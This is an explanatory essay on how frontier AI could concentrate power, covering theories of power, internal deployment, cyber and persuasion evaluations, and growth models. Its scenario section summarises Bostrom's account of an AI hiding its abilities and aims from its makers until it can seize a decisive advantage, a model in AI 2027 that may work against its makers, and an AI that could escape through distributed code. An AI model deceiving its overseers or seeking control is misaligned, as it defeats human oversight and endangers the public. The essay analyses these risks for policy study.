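# How advanced AI could concentrate power in a few hands, and how that is assessed

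## Power, its concentration, and who gets a new AI first

Power is the ability to secure outcomes even against resistance, and it becomes more concentrated when fewer people or organisations hold a growing share of it. Political scientists have long studied this in governments, armies and monopolies, but its application to artificial intelligence (AI) is recent. A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, because training one takes enormous computing power. Whoever trains such a model can also use it first. If the model can do important work, such as finding flaws in other people's computer systems or speeding up research, its developer and any government or customer it gives access to will for a while have a capability that rivals and the public lack.

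People disagree about how much that head start is worth. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. It also concedes that power might stay spread out by default, for instance if commercial competition keeps bringing better models to consumers.

### Having resources and getting one's way

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the chance that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that chance rests on. It could rest on guns, money, charm or software. Weber used a narrower term, often translated as authority, for the chance that people will obey a command. He wrote that a big bank has power over other banks if it can force them into a cartel, but has authority only if it can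 give them orders and expect obedience regardless of what the orders contain. The distinction matters for AI because a company could dictate the price of a service nobody can do without, while a president whose soldiers were machines could give orders. Both would have power in Weber's sense, but we could learn little about the president's position from evidence about the company's.

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, made the idea measurable, at least on paper. On his account A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not have done anyway. Let $p_1$ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and $p_2$ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power is the difference:

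$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

Dahl's example was a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him politely and the chance stays at 1 in 100, then $M$ is zero and Dahl has no power over Jones's holiday reading. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99 in 100, $M$ is 0.98.

Dahl says a full statement about power has four parts. The base is everything A could draw on, such as a president's patronage or veto. The means are what A does with the base, such as making a promise or a threat. The scope is the range of things A can get B to do, and the amount is $M$. A base has no effect until someone uses it, so comparing two actors' bases, such as their chips, revenue or sole access to a new model, supports only an inference about their power.

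Different kinds of power are harder to convert into one another than one might expect. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post, borrows the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political sources, and gives the example of a powerful FBI bureaucrat who would struggle to become very rich or famous. Conversely, an AI company with record revenue could be unable to stop a law it dislikes.

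Measuring $M$ is hard because $p_2$ describes what would have happened otherwise. Dahl faced this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. No record existed of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. By that measure, a senator who only guessed which way the majority would go and voted with it would look highly influential. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. An AI company would similarly look influential if it loudly backed rules a government was about to adopt anyway. Dahl also doubted that one number could rank everybody's power. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying, but he thought any answer to which of them had more power would be arbitrary.

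An assessment can also miss power that leaves no trace. The political theorist Steven Lukes (2012), in an encyclopedia entry on the concept, points out that power is a capacity, so someone can have it without exercising it. The powerful can keep a grievance off the agenda, so that there is no open dispute, or shape what other people want. If officials never propose a rule because they expect it to displease a company, a count of votes will not show the company's power.

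Stead and Hobbs's 2026 post *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts Weber to define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". They call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Each condition can fail on its own. A company could gain a great deal of power and use it only to charge high prices, and a regime could use AI to repress most of its citizens but fall ten years later. An actor's share of the world's AI chips is relevant to the first condition but barely to the other two.

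### Countries, companies and the people inside them

Power can concentrate in a few countries, a few companies, or a few people within a single organisation. The largest national economy produces about a quarter of world output, while the largest company by revenue, Walmart, takes in the equivalent of around 0.6%, on 80,000 Hours' figures. Even that overstates Walmart's share of output, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from suppliers and national output does not. A company would therefore have to grow much more than a large state before it could dominate the world by economic weight alone.

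Concentration of power inside an organisation is harder to see from outside. Heads of state have depended on generals and senior officials, and chief executives on boards and senior managers, all of whom had the power to refuse or remove them. Stead and Hobbs use the term "unitary leadership" for when loyal AI systems carry out a leader's wishes directly and those people lose that power. Ordinary access restrictions could also concentrate power. As models become more dangerous, organisations have good reasons to limit who may use them, but 80,000 Hours notes that if they do this badly, only a few executives or officials might end up with the strongest capabilities.

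Power can be concentrated at one of these levels but not at another. Ten equally matched companies would look like healthy competition even if each were controlled solely by its founder. A measure meant to spread power at one level can also concentrate it at another. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a government official to do so.

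### Who builds AI, who sells it and who decides what it does

People also often confuse three ways AI can be concentrated, which Barnett (2024) separates in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*. Development is concentrated if few organisations build the leading models. Provision is concentrated if few firms run models and sell access to them. These may not be the firms that built the models, since a developer can license its model to many hosts. Control is concentrated if few people decide what AI systems do. In 2024, Barnett thought that development was becoming concentrated, that there was moderately strong evidence of the same for provision, and that control was more diffuse because many users set the tasks.

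A commenter under *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* objected that one kind of concentration leads to another. Whoever holds the models or the machines can cut everybody else off, and the commenter expected them to do so once AI progress became very fast. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon's cloud business. Amazon owns the servers and has the final say in a conflict, but it depends on its customers' money and could not feasibly use all those machines itself, so in practice the customers decide what runs on them. Contracts and laws could protect users of AI similarly. He granted that observers could wrongly believe control was spread out, since a government could always pass a law to nationalise AI.

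The answer seems right for an ordinary market, but it holds only to the extent that the developer depends on customers. A developer that expects to gain more by keeping its best model for its own work has less reason to rent it out. And no customer contract covers a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. At that point, the same organisation has built the model, runs it and sets its tasks.

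### The order of access

A new model can pass through four stages as access to it widens. The release gap is the time between a model's first internal use and the general release of that model or an equally able one.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | What the developer chooses to disclose, or must disclose by law |
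| Restricted release | Customers or governments that the developer has chosen | Any public announcement, and what the chosen users may repeat |
| General release | Anyone who signs up or pays | The model's behaviour, often with a technical paper or a "model card" describing it |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | The trained parameters, though usually not the training code or data |

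Not every model takes every step. Some developers publish a model's weights on the day they announce it, and others never publish any.

The stages adapt an older scale from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which has six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud, downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar table, with Google's Flamingo as the example of a fully closed model. These scales measure what outsiders can do with a model, which is sensible if the worry is misuse by outsiders. They are less suited to questions of power, because they class both an unused research model and one that does its developer's research around the clock as fully closed.

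*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, calls that second kind of use internal deployment. In April 2025, it reported that governance of the internal use of highly advanced systems appeared to be absent. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still found limited external oversight, but it cited emerging rules in California, New York and the European Union that call for private periodic reports. It proposes that developers disclose a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, what safety measures apply and who oversees it. A private report helps the regulator but gives rivals and the public no new information.

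Outsiders can learn much more about a model after its general release. Firms often publish a technical paper and test results with a new model, as *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes, and users can try it themselves. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often make improvements when the public can see problems, but internal use doesn't expose problems in this way. The same paper lists differences in configuration, access privileges and tasks between internal and external use, so even after general release, the model that outsiders test may differ somewhat from the one the developer runs.

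Restricted release is the stage people argue about most. The developer offers the model through an interface it controls, which the researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access. This lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor customers and revoke their access, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it. It can keep a dangerous capability away from criminals, but it also lets the developer choose who gets ahead. Solaiman had already described a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risks. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that the industry has resolved it the wrong way, with a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. He accepts that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons. He disagrees with defenders of restricted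 release about whether a capability is more dangerous when many people have it or when few do, and the answer could well differ from one capability to the next.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define how it behaves, gives up most of its control over the model. Others can then reuse and modify the model, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Some people will still be better able to use the model than others, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware. The *Extreme power concentration* post on LessWrong points out that a few chip makers and cloud companies supply this hardware.

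### A high level and a rising one

Power can be highly concentrated without becoming more concentrated, and the same is true of income. 80,000 Hours reports that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day while the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion between them, but also that global income inequality is falling. An AI industry could show the reverse pattern if it had ten developers of similar size and one had begun to pull away from the rest. A snapshot of their sizes would look reassuring because it would miss that trend.

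One careful measurement and a standard for comparison are enough to show that power is concentrated, but showing that it is becoming more concentrated requires measuring the same thing in the same way at least twice. This is hard in AI because the products, and the definition of the market, change every few months. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite score intended to capture both the magnitude and the direction of power imbalances. Even a well-measured rise in concentration would not show whether AI caused it or whether it could be reversed.

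### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe power directly, so researchers infer it from indicators. In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff lists four that his field has used: who benefits, who governs, who wins disputes and who has a reputation for power. Each misleads in its own way, so he recommends combining very different indicators in the hope that their errors cancel out.

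There are also several types of evidence on AI. Scenarios and capability tests help assess whether private access to an AI could be turned into power, and which skills the AI would need. Growth models show under what assumptions an early lead widens or closes. Political theory explains why rulers have needed other people, and so what might change if they no longer did. History shows what states and firms did with earlier technological leads. Release records show how long developers and their chosen customers have had models to themselves, and market data show who holds the bases of power in Dahl's sense. Researchers build composite indices to capture what market shares miss, and survey experts for probabilities where there is nothing yet to measure.

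Domhoff's hope that errors cancel out holds only partly here, because release records, many capability tests and some of the market figures all depend on what the same few companies choose to disclose. These sources could easily err in the same direction.

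## How a few people could gain from an AI the public has not seen

Outsiders can rarely see what a company's staff do with an unreleased model, so much of the thinking about what those staff could gain from one began as fiction. A story can show that a chain of events is coherent and draw attention to a step that people had overlooked, but it is weak evidence about how likely the events are. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, because all the details would have to come true. Researchers can check some of the steps one at a time by testing real models, and they have now quantified a few that were pure speculation ten years ago.

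### Four accounts of a hidden lead

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company. Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. The team builds an AI called Prometheus, which is at first good at little except programming other AI systems. It spends its first day redesigning itself, and by that evening it can earn money by doing small online jobs under the names of invented people. The team earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on rented computing. Its money doubles every eight hours until it is making about $1 million a day, when jobs run short and making more would attract attention.

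The team then opens a streaming service for animated series. After three months, the service takes in over $100 million a day. The team uses the profits to build data centres and set up shell companies. Engineers at these companies turn research reports written by Prometheus into new technology. The team also starts free news channels, which spend about two years mostly earning trust before they begin to shift their audiences' politics. Parties running on the team's programme win one election after another, and an alliance of the team's companies gradually takes over the work of national governments.

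In an earlier scenario, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI itself schemes to take power. It becomes very good at improving itself, then enters what Bostrom calls a covert preparation phase, in which it hides its abilities and aims from its makers. It acts openly only once nobody can stop it. Bostrom lists the skills that would help such an AI besides self-improvement: strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A human group with an obedient AI could use the same skills. The group would already have bank accounts, lawyers and legal rights, but it would have to be sure that its AI was obedient. Either the AI or the group could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

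*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows an invented company called OpenBrain. Everyone knows the company is the market leader, and only its best model is hidden. OpenBrain keeps a model called Agent-2 for its own AI research and lets few people know how capable it is. It later releases a smaller model to the public, weaker than the one it is using by then. The secrecy fails once when Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and again when a whistleblower tells the press that a later model may be working against its makers.

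Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which treats the same danger as a policy problem. The paper describes a developer that uses its models to speed up its own research, pulls ahead of its competitors and accumulates power that nobody outside the company detects. In this account, nobody means harm, and the company need not have planned the outcome.

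These four accounts agree on a good deal, but they are not independent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* cites *AI 2027*, Tegmark wrote after Bostrom, and all four rely on the idea that AI could greatly speed up AI research. If that feedback loop turns out to be weak, the fastest step in each account would no longer hold.

### What staff can do that customers cannot

*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes three features of internal use that could make a model more useful to its developer than to anyone else. The developer may apply weaker safeguards, so the model refuses fewer requests. The model may have privileged access to the company's code, data and computing clusters. The company may also reserve special uses for it, especially research on the next generation of AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a company's current choices about internal use also determine what it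 can offer outsiders later.

All three features can have innocent explanations. Safety researchers may need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and engineers have little use for a coding assistant that can't read their code. But the three features together mean that an employee could get much more work out of the same trained parameters than a customer could.

Checks at the point of release come too late to address risks from a model's use inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this objection to the safety policies of leading developers, which concentrated on testing models before public release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that this approach makes sense for cars and children's toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. An AI model that does important work inside the company can cause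 harm, or give the company an advantage, before it is released.

The scenarios share four main routes from such a model to power: commerce, spying and hacking, persuasion, and science.

### Trading and selling products

Money is the most flexible gain, since the holder can spend it on computing power, staff, lawyers or political donations. Financial markets seem the obvious place to make it, because a person with better predictions than everyone else could trade on them without manufacturing anything or finding customers.

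Forecasting tournaments give some idea of how well AI predicts. In the summer of 2025 a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition against human forecasters, and newer systems may well do better. But predicting well is not the same as trading well. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some event happens and trades at a price of $p$ dollars, while an AI correctly puts the probability of the event at $q$. A buyer's expected profit per contract, in dollars and before fees, is:

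$$q - p$$

If the price is 60 cents and the true probability is 70%, the buyer gains 10 cents on average. If the price is already 70 cents, the buyer gains nothing on average, even with a perfectly accurate forecast. A forecaster can do fairly well in a tournament by staying close to the crowd's average, which is usually a good forecast, but a trader who does so makes no money. Buying at 60 cents also pushes the price up towards 70 cents, so the profit is limited by how much other people will sell below 70 cents.

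Tegmark's fictional team decides against trading on the stock market because new rules on derivatives have narrowed its options and it expects to earn far more by selling its own products. It also rejects computer games, though it thinks it could soon make $10 billion from them. A game has to run on the buyer's computer with full access to the hardware, and the team fears that Prometheus could use the code to escape. A real company might be similarly wary of giving customers its best model's work, though it could be less cautious if its competitors were close behind.

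Trading leaves records with brokers and exchanges, and rivals would see their own results get worse. In Tegmark's story, investment firms around the world find that trading algorithms that used to work now do worse than simple index funds. They realise someone is outsmarting them, but they don't know who.

A company can sell a product without revealing how it was made. The streaming service's growth soon leads people to speculate that its owners have a powerful AI. The team answers with a cover story about independent film producers in remote towns, and hires real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus. The cover story is probably the least believable part of the plot. At $100 million a day, the service would take in more than $36 billion a year, and its banks, auditors and tax authorities would ask about large payments to suppliers that barely exist.

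A real developer would find it easier to hide only the model. It could sell better software, drugs or financial advice under its own name and let people assume it had hired skilled staff. Outsiders would notice the success within months, but they might not learn the cause until the developer released the model or an employee talked.

### Intelligence and cyber operations

With access to other people's networks, the AI's holder could read their plans, research and correspondence, and disrupt their work. This route has some of the best test evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the models try to take over. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

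In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete every step. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Someone who tracked only product announcements would have missed this improvement. AISI remarked that such jumps do not always require a new model release.

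Those ranges had weak security and no active defenders. AISI then built harder ones. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger protections, and its designers did not plant a way in. They had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

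| Range | Model | Runs in which it took over the network |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
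| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The setting still favoured the attacker. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The network ran automated protection software but had no human or AI to respond to an attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

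Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for future tests to include active defenders. Tests on real systems also show a large, though less complete, improvement. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

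AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. This exaggerates the danger from criminals with ordinary accounts, but makes the test more realistic for assessing the danger from the developer itself, because its staff may well have a version with lower safeguards.

A developer's lead in cyber capabilities may not last long. In July 2026, AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models it tested performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI counted from the closed model's release, so the developer's lead was longer if its staff had used the model before then. AISI cautioned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made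 that April.

Break-ins leave traces in the victim's records. A good security team could notice one within hours, but a careless organisation might never notice. Working out that an unreleased model was responsible would be harder. The best clue might be an attack that no publicly available model could have carried out, but outsiders can misjudge what models can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that some people had thought Mythos Preview was little better than GPT-5.5 because several tests used an early version, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic's chosen partners had received.

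A cyber advantage also tends to shrink with use. Once defenders learn how an attacker got in, they can fix the flaw and warn others, so the attacker has to decide which targets are worth the risk of losing it.

Prometheus reads the internet so closely that the team's news channels are usually first with a story. A government or company could use a private model in the same way to spy on its rivals and anticipate what they will do, without breaking in. This would often be legal and leave almost no trace. However, the model could only work from what people had published or what the holder already had on file.

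### Persuasion

The holder could use the AI to persuade people, gaining votes, donations, customers or support for a law. The most thorough test compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

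| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, against the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans had good reason to try hard, since the top prize for everyone except the randomly recruited workers was £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

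The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. False claims persuaded people roughly as well as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

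A fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of this wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original conversation. An effect of 1.9 points could still matter in a close election, but only if the persuader could reach enough people. Running the AI is cheap, but each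 conversation also takes a voter's time. The median political conversation lasted 14 minutes, with participants who were paid to take part. At that length, talking to a million voters one by one would take about 233,000 hours of their time.

The study used commercial systems, such as ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, which a rival campaign could also buy. The advantage came from the number of claims, and public models can already produce claims in bulk, so an unreleased model might add less here than in hacking. This is a guess, because nobody has published the same test on a model that only its developer can use.

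Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could also concentrate if every campaign uses AI from the same few suppliers. These suppliers can influence the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if all campaigns have equal access. A supplier would keep its instructions to the model private, and its advantage would grow as more people used its public product.

Outsiders could look for a slant by asking a public model the same political questions many times and comparing its answers. They would find a strong slant quickly, but a slight one, or one that applied only to certain users, could go unnoticed for much longer. A covert campaign that used AI to talk to voters would leave different traces, such as large numbers of new accounts that message strangers, but the platforms would see these before journalists or researchers did. In Tegmark's story, commentators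 notice a push towards the political centre well before anybody learns who owns the channels. The team also takes about two years to build its audience, which fits the experiments better than the idea that an AI could talk anyone into anything.

### Scientific discovery

A private source of inventions could give its holder patents, cheaper energy, better chips or new weapons. The Omega Team gets its inventions built by sending research reports to engineers in several places and telling each group that the reports came from colleagues at another site. Within two years it has better computer hardware than anyone else, which it keeps for Prometheus instead of selling.

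The story makes the very strong assumption that Prometheus can already predict what will work, so the engineers hardly need trial and error. Many experiments are necessary because nobody has the relevant data yet, and better analysis of existing papers can't always replace them. Even in the story, the new weight-loss and cancer drugs have to go through clinical trials. Whoever held such an AI would still have to wait for any factories, rare materials or regulatory approval they needed, however quickly it came up with ideas.

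It would also have to deal with people who could reveal what it was doing. Suppliers would notice unusual orders, and engineers would wonder where the designs came from. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, and a company that doesn't file gives up legal protection against anyone who makes the same discovery. Outsiders would probably notice something unusual within a year or two, and much sooner if the holder sold the invention, but they might well not connect it to an AI. In Tegmark's scenario, the public sees a wonderful boom in technology from firms in South Korea, Finland, Germany and elsewhere, and doesn't realise that one group controls them all.

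AI research is different because it is done mostly in software. A developer can test ideas on computers it already has and use the results to build a better model, without a patent, a factory or an outside customer. Charnock and colleagues report that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate this work. A company that expands its research by running more copies of a model also doesn't have to advertise for more researchers, which would have revealed the expansion to competitors. The first clear sign could be that the company releases its next model or that no new model appears.

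### Why a good test result is not yet power

In Dahl's terms, a test result describes part of a holder's base. It doesn't tell us what the holder can get anyone to do.

Part of the difference is scale. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security, so a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, which is little for a large company. But real networks differ from each other, the attacker must first get in, and stolen files are no use until someone finds the important ones and acts on them. A model could do some of this work too, but it would then have to do a series of steps well, including some that no test has covered, and a failure at any step could expose the operation.

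Secrecy also requires greater sacrifices the more aggressively the holder uses its lead. Tegmark's fictional team limits its early earnings to avoid attention, makes only cartoons so that nobody asks who the actors are, and uses its best hardware only to upgrade Prometheus. All of these choices slow it down or cost it money. A real developer would also have far more employees, investors and contractors to keep quiet. It could avoid much of this trouble by staying within the law and openly doing what a very successful company does. Outsiders would then have less to investigate, but the developer would find it harder to seize power suddenly.

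How much a few people could gain also depends on how well others can defend themselves. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as a chance for defenders to prepare, provided they have access to the most capable closed systems. The NCSC wants organisations to fix security flaws within hours instead of days. Voters can hear from the opposing campaign, which may have bought an equally persuasive model. The tests mostly left out such responses. Zero Energy had no security team, and nobody in the persuasion experiments argued back for the other side. A developer that gives defenders early access to its model reduces its own ability to exploit their weaknesses. If it keeps the model secret instead, its targets may first learn what the model can do when someone uses it against them.

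## When an early lead in AI would last

Open-weight models have recently caught up with the best closed ones within months. Even a lead that short could matter if the leader used those months to pull further ahead, or to take something that rivals could not take back. The arithmetic of pulling ahead is fairly simple, and most of the disagreement is about whether its assumptions would hold for AI.

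### Growing faster or growing first

Suppose country A produces 20% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After $t$ years, the ratio of A's output to everyone else's is:

$$\frac{20}{80} \times \left(\frac{1.30}{1.03}\right)^t$$

The ratio reaches 1 after about 6 years, so A then produces half of world output. After about 15 years it reaches 9, and A produces 90%.

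This result requires a very large gap in growth rates for 15 years. In RAND's growth model for 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If A grew by 6.8% a year instead of 30%, it would take about 38 years to reach half of world output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considered nine objections to the idea of much faster growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody could yet be highly confident of it.

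It is also odd to assume that the rest of the world keeps growing at 3% a year. If AI lets A grow by 30% a year, other countries will want the same AI and may get it later. Suppose a rival follows A's path exactly, but a year late. The rival's output today is what A's was a year ago, so the ratio of A's output to the rival's equals the factor by which A grew over the past year. If A always grows by 30% a year, that ratio stays at 1.3, so the rival never catches up but doesn't fall further behind in relative terms.

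If growth itself speeds up, the ratio widens. A simple way to model this is to make output proportional to $1/(T-t)$, where $t$ is the current date and $T$ is a date at which the formula gives infinite output. If the follower is behind by a lag $L$, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is:

$$\frac{1/(T-t)}{1/(T-t+L)} = 1 + \frac{L}{T-t}$$

A lag of one year gives these ratios:

| Time left until T | Leader's output divided by follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
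|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.1 | 52% |
| 5 years | 1.2 | 55% |
| 1 year | 2 | 67% |
| 3 months | 5 | 83% |
| 1 month | 13 | 93% |

The follower makes no mistakes in this model. It takes every step the leader took, one year later, but that one-year delay puts it further and further behind as growth speeds up.

Output can't become infinite, so the formula can only describe a period before growth hits some limit. After that, the gap narrows as growth slows, just as it widened when growth sped up. Once growth has fallen to 5% a year, a leader with a one-year head start is only 5% ahead. This kind of economic lead would be temporary unless the leader used it to secure something more durable.

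*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast technological progress would cause, uses this argument to explain how AI could concentrate wealth even if all countries were on the same growth path. Growth in its example is steeper than in the one above. If output follows $e^{t^2}$ and the leader is one unit of time ahead, the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at $t=1$ and about 150 times as large at $t=2$. The units are arbitrary, so these figures aren't forecasts.

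According to the paper, growth is likely to accelerate because robots and AI could do nearly all the work. Today, a country that builds more factories eventually runs out of people to work in them. If machines could run the factories and build new ones, industry could keep doubling without more workers, and each doubling would take less time as technology improved.

Gaps between countries widened the last time growth sped up. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, noted in a post that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. But Mali did not follow Britain's path with a fixed delay, so the comparison is better evidence that technology can spread very slowly than that the formula is right.

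### Trade and copying

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, asks whether a country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. It starts from a model in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, because the country can spend that output on robots and AI that serve as extra labour. Larger countries therefore grow faster. If country A starts out twice as large as country B, it will be 11 times as large by the time it is nine-tenths of the way to $T$, the date when its output becomes infinite in the model.

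This assumes that the two countries don't trade. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a bloc with three times its output. In the model, that bloc would outgrow the US. To win alone, a country would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the US could get there by leading in AI, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. Britain's rise took several generations, so the comparison is loose. The US and its allies already produce more than half of world output and could try to outgrow the rest of the world as a group.

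Members of such a group would have to worry about being shut out themselves later. If 51 of 100 equal partners shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might prefer that nobody be shut out in the first place. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from splitting off.

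Leaving the trading system would also be expensive, because no country can make advanced computer chips by itself. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. But a leader whose output doubled every year would recover in under two years, so it might accept that loss or use the threat of a break to get better terms.

Forethought is fairly convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader. Inventing a technology is much harder than imitating it, and countries such as Japan and China grew very quickly in the 20th century by adopting existing technology. When OpenAI announced o1, even a graph of how its performance rose with computing power helped others reproduce the model.

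The leader's companies would also spread the technology by selling it. Suppose the US had the best AI. Most of the world's workers and factories would still be in other countries, so American companies could earn a great deal by having their AI instruct, say, German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its companies, which Forethought thinks would take a large, coordinated effort. That effort could come from a group of allies that extended today's export controls on AI chips, or from a small group that had seized control of the government.

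A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought secrets would be easier to keep once AI did the research, because no human would know the important details, leaving spies with nobody to recruit, and because a more advanced AI could defend its own computers better. The commenter concluded that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The argument seems reasonable for research secrets, but it doesn't apply to products, since anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. It also assumes that the leader's advantage lasts. If progress in software slowed while industry still had years of growth ahead, other countries could get equally good AI and build their own factories with it.

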